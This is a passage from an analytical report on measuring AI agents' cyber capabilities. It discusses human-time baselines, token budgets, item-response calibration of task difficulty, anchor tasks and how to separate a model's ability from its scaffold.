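AISI checked whether the February figure depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks over roughly the same period. Together with Lyptus's 5.7 months, these estimates are reasonable evidence that horizons were doubling about twice a year or faster, but weaker evidence about the length of any particular model's horizon.

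### Whose working time?

The first-solve times for Cybench's tasks measure how long the fastest team in a competition took to submit each flag, not how long a typical professional would need to work on the task. They are still attractive to evaluators who can't afford to hire experts, because they come from experts' actual results.

One reason is that the fastest of many teams is unusually fast. Suppose a typical team needs ten hours for a puzzle, and about two thirds of teams take between five and twenty hours. If times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fastest of 100 teams will finish in about 1.8 hours, and the fastest of 1,000 in about 1.1 hours. The same puzzle would therefore look easier in a competition with more teams.

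Teams can also split up the work. If five people spend two hours on a puzzle together, the recorded time is two hours, although the puzzle took ten hours of labour. But a team may work on other puzzles first, which makes the recorded time too long. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* accounts for teamwork by defining its "hacking horizon" as the time a top professional team of five would need, so a two-hour task in that forecast may represent ten hours of work.

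A reader of Peters's study pointed out that first-solve times do not show how long a typical expert would take. Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason why the six-minute horizon was so far below METR's figure of about an hour for software tasks. He had used Cybench's times as reference points when estimating times for the other puzzles, so any distortion would have affected those estimates too.

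If every recorded time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor and the doubling time doesn't change. The doubling time is wrong only if the factor changes with the length of the task. Suppose the true horizon rises from 1 minute to 64 minutes in two years, which is six doublings, or one every four months. If the study records the one-minute tasks correctly but records only a quarter of the true time for the hour-long ones, the horizon seems to rise only to 16 minutes, which is four doublings, or one every six months.

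Such uneven errors are likely, because evaluators often get their short and long times in different ways. Peters estimated the times for short commands but used first-solve times for the longest puzzles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts 96 tasks with measured times among the 162 longer tasks in METR's suite. METR has only a researcher's estimate for tasks that nobody completed. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and has few timings for the longest ones.

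Even proper timings can mislead, because they depend on which people are counted. METR's average leaves out people who failed, and on a hard task those may be the people who would have needed the longest. *BRIDGE* (2026) reports that the people METR timed had relevant knowledge but no previous familiarity with the particular task. Somebody who maintains the software might finish far sooner. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons* describes advertising for security professionals to work on tasks suited to their skills, so its timings should be shorter than those of a general security worker.

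*AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on AI systems, has some of the longest human times. People took an average of 1,296.5 hours, or 54 full days, to solve one challenge. That figure presumably includes nights, weekends and time spent on other things. Three models solved the challenge in 10% of their attempts, but this doesn't mean they had a 10% chance of doing 1,296 hours of human work. Every model failed on two challenges with averages above 2,000 hours.

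An hour can mean an hour for the fastest team, a well-matched specialist or a capable newcomer, and sometimes it means elapsed time rather than working time. Human times can link two task suites that share no tasks or agents, but only if the evaluators collected the times in comparable ways.

### When the long tasks run out

A horizon is easiest to estimate when an agent solves most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. The strongest models no longer show that pattern on AISI's suite. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

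Results like these put a lower bound on the horizon but hardly any upper bound. If an agent succeeds on every task, the best-fitting horizon is infinite, as is the best-fitting ability. A few failures on short tasks do not set an upper bound, because the fitted success curve may then be flat or even rise with task length. AISI's error bars for the two models extend very far upward for this reason, and they accurately reflect how little the suite can still show about these models.

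The small number of long tasks is also a problem for models that fail some of them. If these six tasks happen to suit AI agents, every recent model's horizon will be overestimated, and leaving out one model at a time will not reveal the error. Lyptus and Peters have the same problem to different degrees. METR's trend excludes models whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours.

AISI keeps its token limit low, at 2.5 million, partly so that models still fail some tasks. Without the cap, AISI says, success rates are so high that horizons can't be calculated. The cap also lets AISI compare models from different years under the same conditions. But it means that some of the failures used to calculate a horizon occur because the model ran out of tokens.

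In later work by AISI covering 78 of its cyber tasks, tasks that took people longer also took agents more tokens, as measured by the successful run that used the fewest. The fitted relationship implies that an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, so an agent's time horizon can reflect how efficiently it uses tokens as well as what it can do.

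Horizons rise steeply when evaluators raise the budget:

| Estimate | Success threshold | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus) | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours at 10 million |
| A recent model (AISI) | 80% | About 40 minutes at 2.5 million | About 4 hours at 50 million |
| The current frontier (AISI) | 80% | About 2 hours at 2.5 million | About 14 hours at 50 million |

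Part of the Lyptus increase may come from second attempts rather than the extra tokens. According to AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If the model started each task from scratch, it got a second attempt as well as a larger token budget, which makes the higher figure closer to a pass@2 result.

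The AISI figures in the table date from about July 2026 and update the estimates it published in May. AISI found that, for models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the larger budget. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. The measured level of ability and its rate of growth therefore both depend on the evaluator's token budget.

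McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, describe a high-budget experiment at AISI with 71 cyber tasks and five runs of each. The agents learned whether each submitted answer was right and could keep trying if it was wrong. This is realistic for a capture-the-flag contest, where competitors usually find out at once whether a flag is correct. A real intruder may get no such signal, or may set off an alarm with a wrong attempt.

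The 14-hour frontier horizon deserves particular caution. AISI's longest task in May took 12 hours, so the estimate is longer than any task in the suite unless AISI has since added longer ones. AISI also penalizes extreme values when it calculates horizons. This penalty acts much like a prior and strongly affects the estimate when an agent has few failures.

AISI listed no newer estimate of cyber horizons among its posts up to late October 2026. For its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, it reported success rates, time and cost. Estimating a horizon requires tasks of varied lengths, which a single range cannot provide. AISI had already left its two older ranges out of its horizon calculation because two were too few.

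### Why evaluators still use human time

AISI acknowledges that agents struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete some that people find hard. It still uses human time because it regards expert timings as a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives, and because time horizons give it a measure of autonomy that it can use to identify trends. The scale stays fixed as agents improve, because a new AI model doesn't change how long a task took a person.

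There is also some evidence that human time reflects a property of tasks that affects agents. Agents used more tokens on tasks that took humans longer, both in AISI's cyber tasks and in 211 of METR's software tasks, though token use varied a lot around the trend. In Peters's study, the curves fitted the results fairly well by the usual statistical measure. These results support using human time as a rough guide to difficulty across a wide range of task lengths, but a three-hour task is not reliably harder than a two-hour one.

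Peters gives a more practical reason, which is that policymakers can understand a horizon. An official who has never heard of a logit can understand that an agent completes six-minute hacking tasks half the time, and can ask what would happen if it did the same with day-long tasks. This is an advantage over a benchmark score or an ability estimate of 1.3. But the official will probably assume that six minutes is how long an ordinary professional would take, and should be told if the time came from an elite team.

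Instead of timing people, evaluators can rate a task's difficulty by the experience it requires, as AISI does for its narrow tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI used 70 tasks at four levels. The easiest level had 18 tasks suited to a technical person with little security background, and the hardest had eight that require at least ten years' experience. AISI compared models' success rates instead of fitting time horizons. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, but on cyber ranges it trailed by up to seven months.

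Lyptus had used horizons to estimate that an earlier version, GLM-5, lagged by 5.7 months. The agreement is encouraging, since the two groups used different tasks and measures of difficulty. A lag in months is also easier to measure than a horizon, because an evaluator only has to find an older model with similar results on the same tasks. But experience levels are too coarse to replace working time in the formula. Nobody knows whether the step from one to three years' experience is as large for an agent as the step from three to ten.

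Timing people is still expensive, especially on long tasks. *BRIDGE* instead estimates difficulty from the results of AI models and converts it into a predicted human time, so evaluators do not have to run a new human study for every benchmark.

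## Task difficulty estimated from the agents' own results

Evaluators who can't afford to time people can estimate a task's difficulty from the response matrix. The simplest estimate is the task's failure rate. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) used it in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* to build CTFTiny, a set of 50 capture-the-flag tasks. They counted how many of 12 earlier agent configurations had solved each task, and labelled a task hard if three or fewer had solved it. The resulting tiers were a fair guide to how other agents would do. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of seven models from 2025, solved all the very easy tasks and over 40% of the hard ones, while the weakest models solved nothing above the easy tier.

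Counting failures ranks tasks correctly by difficulty if the same agents attempted every task equally often. Under the Rasch model, the number of successes on a task then contains all the information about its difficulty, just as an agent's number of successes contains all the information about its ability. The count becomes misleading when strong agents attempted some tasks and weak agents attempted others.

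### Estimating tasks and agents together

Suppose four agents make ten attempts at each task they are given. All four attempt task W, but only the stronger two attempt X and only the weaker two attempt Y.

| | Task W | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 successes | 6 successes | Not attempted |
| Agent B | 8 successes | 6 successes | Not attempted |
| Agent C | 2 successes | Not attempted | 4 successes |
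| Agent D | 2 successes | Not attempted | 4 successes |
| Failure rate | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Estimated difficulty | 0 | 0.98 | −0.98 |

The Rasch model ranks X as the hardest task and Y as the easiest, the reverse of their order by failure rate. The results on W put A and B at an ability of 1.39 and C and D at −1.39. A and B solve X 60% of the time, so its difficulty is 0.41 logits below their ability, at 0.98. C and D solve Y only 40% of the time, so its difficulty is 0.41 logits above their ability, at −0.98. The model predicts that C and D would solve X about 9% of the time. If all four agents had attempted both tasks, the expected failure rates would be 66% on X and 34% on Y.

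With more agents and tasks, software can estimate abilities and difficulties iteratively. It starts with rough estimates of ability, such as the agents' success rates converted to logits. Holding these fixed, it adjusts each task's difficulty until the predicted number of successes on the task equals the actual number. It then holds the difficulties fixed and adjusts each agent's ability in the same way. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

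The further a result (1 for success, 0 for failure) is from the predicted probability of success, the more it changes the estimates. An agent of ability 0 has an 88% chance of solving a task of difficulty −2, so failing it lowers the agent's estimated ability considerably. Failing a task of difficulty 2, which the agent has only a 12% chance of solving, lowers it only slightly. A failure by a strong agent also raises a task's estimated difficulty more than a failure by a weak one. Agents that all attempted the same tasks still rank in order of raw score.

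Real response matrices often have many gaps. *BRIDGE* fitted the two-parameter model to a matrix with only 51% of its cells filled. It then deleted half of the available results at random and fitted the model again. The new difficulties had a correlation of 0.97 with the old ones, and the new abilities 0.99. This is good evidence that calibration can work with limited data, but weaker evidence that it can work with the gaps evaluators leave in practice, which are rarely random. For example, evaluators mostly run new suites on new agents.

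### Eleven agents and 250 repair tasks

*CWE-bench* shows what calibration can add even when every agent has a result for every task. It is a defensive benchmark, so it doesn't directly measure skill at attacking, but its data on current agents are unusually complete. Each task is a real open-source program into which the benchmark's creators inserted a security flaw. The agent must find and repair the flaw without being told what or where it is. A repair passes if it blocks the creators' attacks and the program still works.

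Eleven agents made four attempts at each of the 250 tasks. The creators fitted a Rasch model to the 11,000 results, then refitted it to 300 random resamples of the data (a bootstrap) to see how much the estimates varied. The intervals for the top four agents (Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra) overlapped, so there is little reason to treat their order by pass@1 score, which runs from 67.1% down to 64.2%, as real.

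The agents were grouped into three tiers. For the task of median difficulty, the psychometric model estimates a 77% chance of success for the top tier, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the bottom tier. The gaps between adjacent tiers are almost equal in logits, at about 0.76 each.

Calibration also gives an estimate of the benchmark's remaining headroom. Sixty-six tasks had a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so its predicted chance of solving each one was below 50%. Twenty of them were never solved by any agent. In the refits, the number of tasks above the strongest agent ranged from 48 to 78 (19% to 31% of the benchmark), so the headroom is quite uncertain even with 44 attempts at every task.

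The estimated difficulty includes anything that makes agents fail. *CWE-bench* counts an attempt as a failure if the AI model's safety filter refuses the request, so a task that often triggers the filter will look hard. The statistical model also gives each task one difficulty for all agents, which is only approximately right. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never repaired, and GPT-6 Astra repaired 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Some of this difference is luck, since an agent with a 50% chance of repairing a task fails four times in a row 6% of the time.

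At the average costs that the creators report, the full set of results cost nearly $20,000 in model fees. *Agent psychometrics* tries to avoid such costs for new tasks. It estimates the difficulty of programming tasks from existing results, then trains a simple linear model to predict those difficulties from each task's description, surrounding code, reference solution and tests. On all four coding benchmarks tested, the predicted difficulties forecast success on unseen tasks better than each agent's average success rate did. An evaluator could use the same method to screen draft cyber tasks, though it might not work as well on them.

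### How the mix of difficulties affects a score

Once each task has a difficulty estimate, an evaluator can see the mix of easy and hard tasks in a suite. The mix matters because the average score gives every task the same weight. Suppose two agents have abilities of 1 and 2, and a suite contains only easy tasks (difficulty −2) and hard ones (difficulty 2). The agents score 82% and 89% if 80% of the tasks are easy, but 41% and 60% if 80% are hard. The gap between them grows from 7 points to 19, although their abilities have not changed.

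Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, studied this effect in 25 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, science and other subjects, none of them about cyber skills. They ran 12 models, chosen to cover a wide range of ability, on most of the benchmarks, with up to 32 attempts per question. For the four that test agents, they used public leaderboard results. They fitted a Rasch model to each benchmark, with an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice questions, and rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1.

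Sun and colleagues then calculated how far task difficulties would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks, the distance was at least a tenth of the range. Scores on these benchmarks mostly reflect performance at whichever difficulties are overrepresented. An even spread is only a neutral default, as they acknowledge. An evaluator worried about dangerous abilities may have good reason to put most of the weight on hard tasks, but should state that choice.

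Sun and colleagues tested whether the mix of difficulties affects rankings by selecting a more evenly spread subset of questions from each of eight mathematics benchmarks. They compared the ranking of the 12 models on each benchmark with their ranking on the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.89 with all the questions to 0.93 with the selected ones, while random subsets of the same size brought almost no improvement. Most of the gain came from a few benchmarks, especially Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79. Under the Rasch model, changing the mix can alter the gap between two agents but never their expected order, so part of this improvement must come from chance or from models that don't follow the formula exactly.

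Sun and colleagues also looked for gaps, which are stretches of the difficulty scale with no questions. In 8 of the 25 benchmarks, the largest gap covered at least a tenth of the range. Two of these were agent benchmarks with 45 and 50 tasks, slightly more than Cybench's 40. If an AI model improves only at difficulties inside a gap, its score will not change however many times the evaluator repeats the test. But the Rasch model does not allow such a narrow improvement, because a rise in ability increases the chance of success at every difficulty. Gaps are therefore a serious problem only to the extent that the Rasch model, which was used to find them, is wrong. A suite with no tasks near the best agents' level is a problem whether or not the Rasch model is right.

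### Competition points, expert labels and human time

Many evaluators don't have enough results to calibrate their tasks and must rely on some other sign of difficulty.

The points awarded for each puzzle in a capture-the-flag contest provide a ready-made measure of difficulty. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) divided each puzzle's points by the highest score for any puzzle in the same contest, giving a scale with a maximum of 1. They used published solutions to write 1,996 open-ended questions about the techniques involved. GPT-4o answered nearly 80% correctly when the original puzzle was in the lowest tenth of the scale, but only about 45% when it was in the highest tenth. All five models they tested did worse as the points rose, though Llama 3's accuracy dropped by only a little over ten percentage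 points.

Points therefore contain some information about difficulty for models. But Ji and colleagues tested the knowledge of models that are now old, and did not compare points with difficulties estimated from a response matrix. Points are also scaled separately for each contest, so the hardest puzzle in a beginners' contest scores 1, the same as the hardest in an elite one. In many contests, a puzzle loses value as more teams solve it, so its points roughly measure the share of entrants that failed to solve it.

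Expert labels such as "easy" and "hard" have matched measured difficulty poorly where researchers have checked them. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated Rasch difficulties from the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. On ARC, a set of school science questions, experts' ratings of easy, medium or hard correlated only weakly with these estimates. School grade did no better, and on the harder MMLU-Pro most human-based measures correlated negatively or not at all. The number of reasoning steps in the solution correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another.

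Difficulty labels may work better for cyber tasks than for these exam questions, because a harder cyber task usually involves more work. The evidence is mixed. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the best models solved nearly all the medium-to-hard challenges and a smaller, though still substantial, share of the hardest, as the labels would suggest. But on Irregular's FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. An evaluator can probably rely on labels to tell a beginner's puzzle from an expert's, but not to tell neighbouring tiers apart.

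Researchers have compared human working time with estimated difficulty more directly. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so a value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Tasks | Measure of human time | Agreement with estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 170 software and research tasks (*BRIDGE*) | Working time of people with relevant knowledge | R² = 0.81 |
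| Cybench tasks that at least one model solved (*BRIDGE*) | Time of the fastest team | R² = 0.45 |
| 1,676 tasks from several benchmarks (*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*) | Median completion time | Rank correlation = 0.42 |

The strong result for METR's tasks may be partly due to their wide range, from single computer operations to research projects. Two measures of difficulty can easily both rank a day's project above a single command, but they are less likely to rank two tasks that each take a few hours in the same order. Evaluators need that finer distinction when most of a suite's tasks are close to the limit of what the agents can do.

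The Cybench result is the most relevant to offensive skill. *BRIDGE* used METR's tasks to fit a conversion from difficulty to human time, in which each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.3 times as much time. Applied to Cybench, the conversion predicted times between half and twice the real first-solve time for 92% of the tasks. Predictions based on plain failure rates were far too short. This is direct evidence, on cyber tasks, that accounting for which models failed improves the predictions.

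This success is hard to interpret, however, because METR timed individuals, while Cybench's times come from the fastest team in each contest. If a typical professional would need much longer than the fastest team, then *BRIDGE* underestimates the ordinary working time, and AI models find Cybench's puzzles easier than software tasks that take people equally long. An hour of human work may therefore represent a different level of difficulty for AI models in cybersecurity than in software.

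### When new agents join

The main objection to calibration is that the estimated difficulties depend on the agents in the sample as well as on the tasks. Unlike a recorded human time, an estimated difficulty can change whenever an evaluator adds an agent and refits the model.

Part of the change is only a shift in the scale's zero point, which often depends on the average ability in the sample. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) measured a similar effect in ordinary test scoring. A test-taker's estimated ability moved by 69% of the spread in scores when the surrounding population changed, even though the questions and the test-taker's ability stayed the same. The software used a fixed distribution of abilities, so the change in the population showed up as a change in question difficulty.

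A change in the order of the tasks by difficulty would be worse, because rescaling cannot undo it. For example, if a puzzle hides its flag in a picture and the older agents cannot process images, it will look very hard until agents with vision are tested. Its estimated difficulty will then fall while that of other tasks stays the same.

The available evidence suggests that the order of difficulty is fairly robust. When Sun and colleagues left out each of their 12 models in turn, the new difficulties had an average correlation of 0.99 with the originals, and the lowest correlation was 0.91. Kordi and colleagues tested Qwen3, a newer family of models that they had not used for calibration, and its accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. But neither study used cyber tasks, and leaving out one model in twelve is a much smaller change than two years of progress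 in agents.

Defenders of calibration reply that fixed anchor tasks can keep the scale from shifting. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), for example, calibrates a set of tasks on a reference panel of models and keeps only those that at least one model in the panel solves between 20% and 80% of the time. It then holds the difficulties of these anchors fixed and places later models and new tasks on the same scale.

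Alternatively, an evaluator can calibrate each period separately and use the anchors to put the results on the same scale. If three anchors had difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 last year and have difficulties of −2, −1 and 0 in this year's calibration, adding 1 to all of this year's estimates restores the old scale. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) points out that the anchors only need to hold steady as a group, so the errors can cancel out if one anchor becomes slightly easier and another slightly harder.

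With cyber tasks, the errors may all go in the same direction. Ji and colleagues collected more than 10,000 solutions to contest puzzles from a public website, and any developer's training data could include the same material. If the third anchor's solution leaked and its difficulty this year came out at −1.5 instead of 0, the average correction would be 1.5 instead of 1. Every new agent would then appear half a logit more able than it is. An evaluator can reduce the influence of one odd anchor, for instance by using the median correction, but this doesn't work if most of the anchors have leaked. *CWE-bench* keeps 150 of its 250 tasks private to guard against such leaks.

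Anchors also become less useful as agents improve. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* acknowledges that its anchors locate a model poorly if the model's ability lies outside the range of the original panel, and it generates new tasks at the model's level to extend the scale. To calibrate new questions without refitting everything, Sun and colleagues run models of known ability on each one and estimate only its difficulty, leaving the abilities fixed. To do the same with cyber tasks, an evaluator would need older agents that can solve the new tasks at least occasionally, and would have to run them with the same scaffold and token budget as before.

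## Separating the model from its scaffold and token budget

An ability estimate describes the whole agent, so a different scaffold or token budget can change the estimate even if the model stays the same. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* by Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) tested one mid-range model in five scaffolds on 33 of Cybench's tasks. The model solved 15 tasks in each of the two best scaffolds but only 7 in the worst. It attempted each task only once per scaffold, so luck may explain part of the gap. The worst scaffold also stopped a run after 100 turns or $10 of spending, so a tight budget may explain another part. The scaffolds also differed in which tasks the model solved. In one scaffold it solved only 10 tasks, but these included one that it didn't solve in any of the other four.

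Evaluators should choose which ability to report based on the decision it will inform. A company buying a security agent needs to know how well that agent works as sold. A government institute judging the danger of a new model needs an estimate of the model's ability that isn't tied to one scaffold or token budget, because attackers can put the model in their own scaffold and pay for more tokens.

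### Two meanings of "latent"

Psychometricians call ability latent because they can't observe it directly and must infer it from successes and failures. AI evaluators also use the word for skill that a model has but a weak test setup fails to bring out. Bringing it out is called elicitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target for elicitation as the score a model would probably reach after the kind of improvement a motivated bad actor would make, such as better prompts, further training or more computing per attempt.

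Weak elicitation can lead a test to greatly underestimate a model's ability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, in a simple scaffold. The model solved 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it.

Item response theory can estimate only the statistical kind of latent ability. It uses only the response matrix, which records a failure caused by a clumsy tool the same way as one caused by lack of skill. Suppose a model would have an ability of 2 logits in a good scaffold, but the evaluator's scaffold lowers it by 1.5. The estimate will settle near 0.5, and adding tasks will only shrink its standard error. If the poor scaffold lowers every model's ability by 1.5 logits, treating every task as 1.5 logits harder would predict the results equally well, so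 the data would not reveal the problem.

Only a test with a better setup can reveal the hidden skill, and even that test can't prove that no more skill remains hidden. According to the Google DeepMind report, a model's performance can always be improved further, so there is no clear stopping point. An evaluator therefore has to state how much effort the estimate assumes, such as a given computing budget and a month of an engineer's time.

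*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants. Changing the scaffold alone moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted before the experiment that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models.

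### Splitting ability into parts

An evaluator who has results from several setups can try to estimate what each part of the agent contributes. The simplest model adds the parts together:

θ = model + scaffold + budget

The chance of success still depends on θ − b. A scaffold whose value is 0.7 logits higher than another's doubles the odds of success for every model on every task. Adding 1 to every model's value and subtracting 1 from every scaffold's value leaves all predictions the same, so the evaluator must pick a reference scaffold and a reference budget and set their values to zero.

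An evaluator can separate the effects of the model, scaffold and token budget only if the tested agents share some of these parts. Suppose Model 1 has an ability of 1.5 in scaffold A, and Model 2 has an ability of 0.8 in scaffold B. The difference of 0.7 could come from the models, the scaffolds or both. If the evaluator also runs Model 1 in scaffold B and gets 0.9, then A adds 0.6 more to ability than B, and Model 1 is only 0.1 better than Model 2. In a larger set of results, a chain of shared models and scaffolds must connect all the agents. To estimate the effect of the budget, the evaluator must also run some model-scaffold pairs at more than one budget.

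Those three results are enough to calculate the parts but not to check that they add up. If they do, Model 2 should have an ability of 1.4 in scaffold A. If the evaluator runs that pair and gets 0.5, scaffold A helps one model and harms the other, and no single value for the scaffold fits both. Statisticians call this an interaction.

Examiners worked out the same arithmetic for exams with human markers, some of whom are more severe than others. The many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989, puts the severity of each marker, or rater, on the same scale as ability and difficulty. For a pass-or-fail mark, the equation in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) reduces to

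log-odds of a pass = ability − difficulty − severity

A helpful scaffold has the same role in the formula as a lenient rater, though a rater judges a finished answer while a scaffold helps produce it. The usual many-facet Rasch model also assumes that a rater is equally severe with everyone, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. The assumption is more doubtful for scaffolds because developers often train a model and build its scaffold together.

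### What *Agent psychometrics* found

*Agent psychometrics* applies the split to public results from four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro test whether agents can fix problems in real software projects. Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers a wide range of work in a computer terminal, and GSO tests whether agents can make programs run faster. Because these benchmarks test coding rather than hacking, the results can show whether the method works but don't measure any model's offensive cyber ability.

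The four leaderboards share few agents but many models and scaffolds. Estimating a separate ability for each model and each scaffold therefore provides enough overlap to put all four on one scale. This approach has no term for the token budget, and it leaves out agents that combine several models or whose model is undisclosed.

The study predicts the difficulty of new tasks from two descriptions of each task. The first is a long list of numbers that a language model produces from the task's text and solution. The second is a set of 15 ratings by AI models, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs and how hard it is to check an answer.

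The table shows how well the predictions separated successes from failures. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The baseline is a simple average success rate, and the last column shows an item response model fitted to these same results.

| What was new | Benchmark | Baseline | Prediction | Results already seen |
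|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Model-scaffold pairs | SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Model-scaffold pairs | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
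| The whole benchmark | GSO | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Predictions for a whole new benchmark beat the baseline but fell far short of the last column, so they are only useful as a rough first estimate. Adding the surrounding code, the tests and the correct solution to the task description improved the AI ratings' score on SWE-bench Verified from 0.79 to 0.85. Cyber evaluators have a correct solution for most capture-the-flag tasks, but not for targets with no planted flaw.

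The scores for new model-scaffold pairs look excellent, but every such test used a model and a scaffold that had each appeared in other pairs. The high baselines also show that much of this success comes from knowing which tasks are hard. The study tried seven alternatives to adding the model's and scaffold's abilities, and six scored about as well. Adding the abilities scored 0.939 and taking the larger of the two scored 0.937, so this measure is too coarse to establish that the abilities add.

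The estimates for models match their reputations, with GPT-3.5 last and Gemini 3.1 Pro first. The estimates for scaffolds are less convincing. Anthropic's widely used Claude Code came 65th of 72, at −0.71 logits, which would halve a model's odds of success compared with a scaffold at zero. It ranked this low because it appeared on only one of the four benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds, including Factory Droid and Goose.

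That summarizes those results fairly but doesn't reliably indicate Claude Code's value elsewhere. In the Cybench comparison by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, which used a different model and different tasks, a scaffold built around Claude Code tied for first of five. The estimates for many other scaffolds rest on even less data. Forty-six of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once, and those of the 46 that appeared with a strong model tended to get a high estimate.

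### Do the parts really add up?

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether the contributions of model and scaffold to ability simply add, by including a third term for each pairing of the two. If they do, this term should be zero. On 166 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the pairing for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so for most submissions this division depended almost entirely on the statistical model's prior assumptions.

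Bulut then kept only the 35 submissions in which every model was paired with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. The shares became 81%, 14% and 5%, although the model's share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 93%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where far more models share scaffolds, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%. On both benchmarks, the pairing term was too large to be due to chance but small compared with the differences between models.

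*Agent psychometrics* found a correlation of 0.97 between its model abilities and those from a single fixed scaffold, Terminus 2, but its model abilities were based partly on the same Terminus 2 results. Bulut also repeated this check, removing those results before estimating the abilities, and still found a correlation of 0.95 across 25 models. This is good evidence that separating the model from its scaffold captures something real about the model when the results overlap enough.

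Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, are more pessimistic about the same leaderboard, concluding that no fixed correction for the scaffold can recover a ranking of the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks depending on the scaffold, a range of 29.8 percentage points, while the thirty best submissions were all within 8.8 points of each other. The best scaffold also depended on the model. A scaffold from the company EPAM beat another called Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but lost to it with GPT-4o.

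The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the share of variance due to specific model-scaffold pairings depends on which models are in the data. Bulut's submissions solved between 0.4% and 79.2% of tasks, and any pairing effect looks small beside such large differences. In the 35 overlapping submissions, the typical pairing effect was about 0.56 logits, enough to raise a 50% chance of success to 64%. Adding separate model and scaffold effects is accurate enough to distinguish a leading model from one two years older, but not to rank the leading models.

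More tasks would not solve this problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how reliably nine agent benchmarks rank agents and the models inside them. Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences, so 1 would mean a ranking free of error. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete agents but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models would reach

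V(model) / (V(model) + V(pairing) / n)

V(model) is the variance between models, V(pairing) is the variance due to particular pairings of model and scaffold, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the limit on reliability is 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. On the nine benchmarks, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the individual figures are uncertain. None is a cyber benchmark, but the formula applies equally to cyber tests, where evaluators often run each model in just one scaffold.

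### What a larger budget adds

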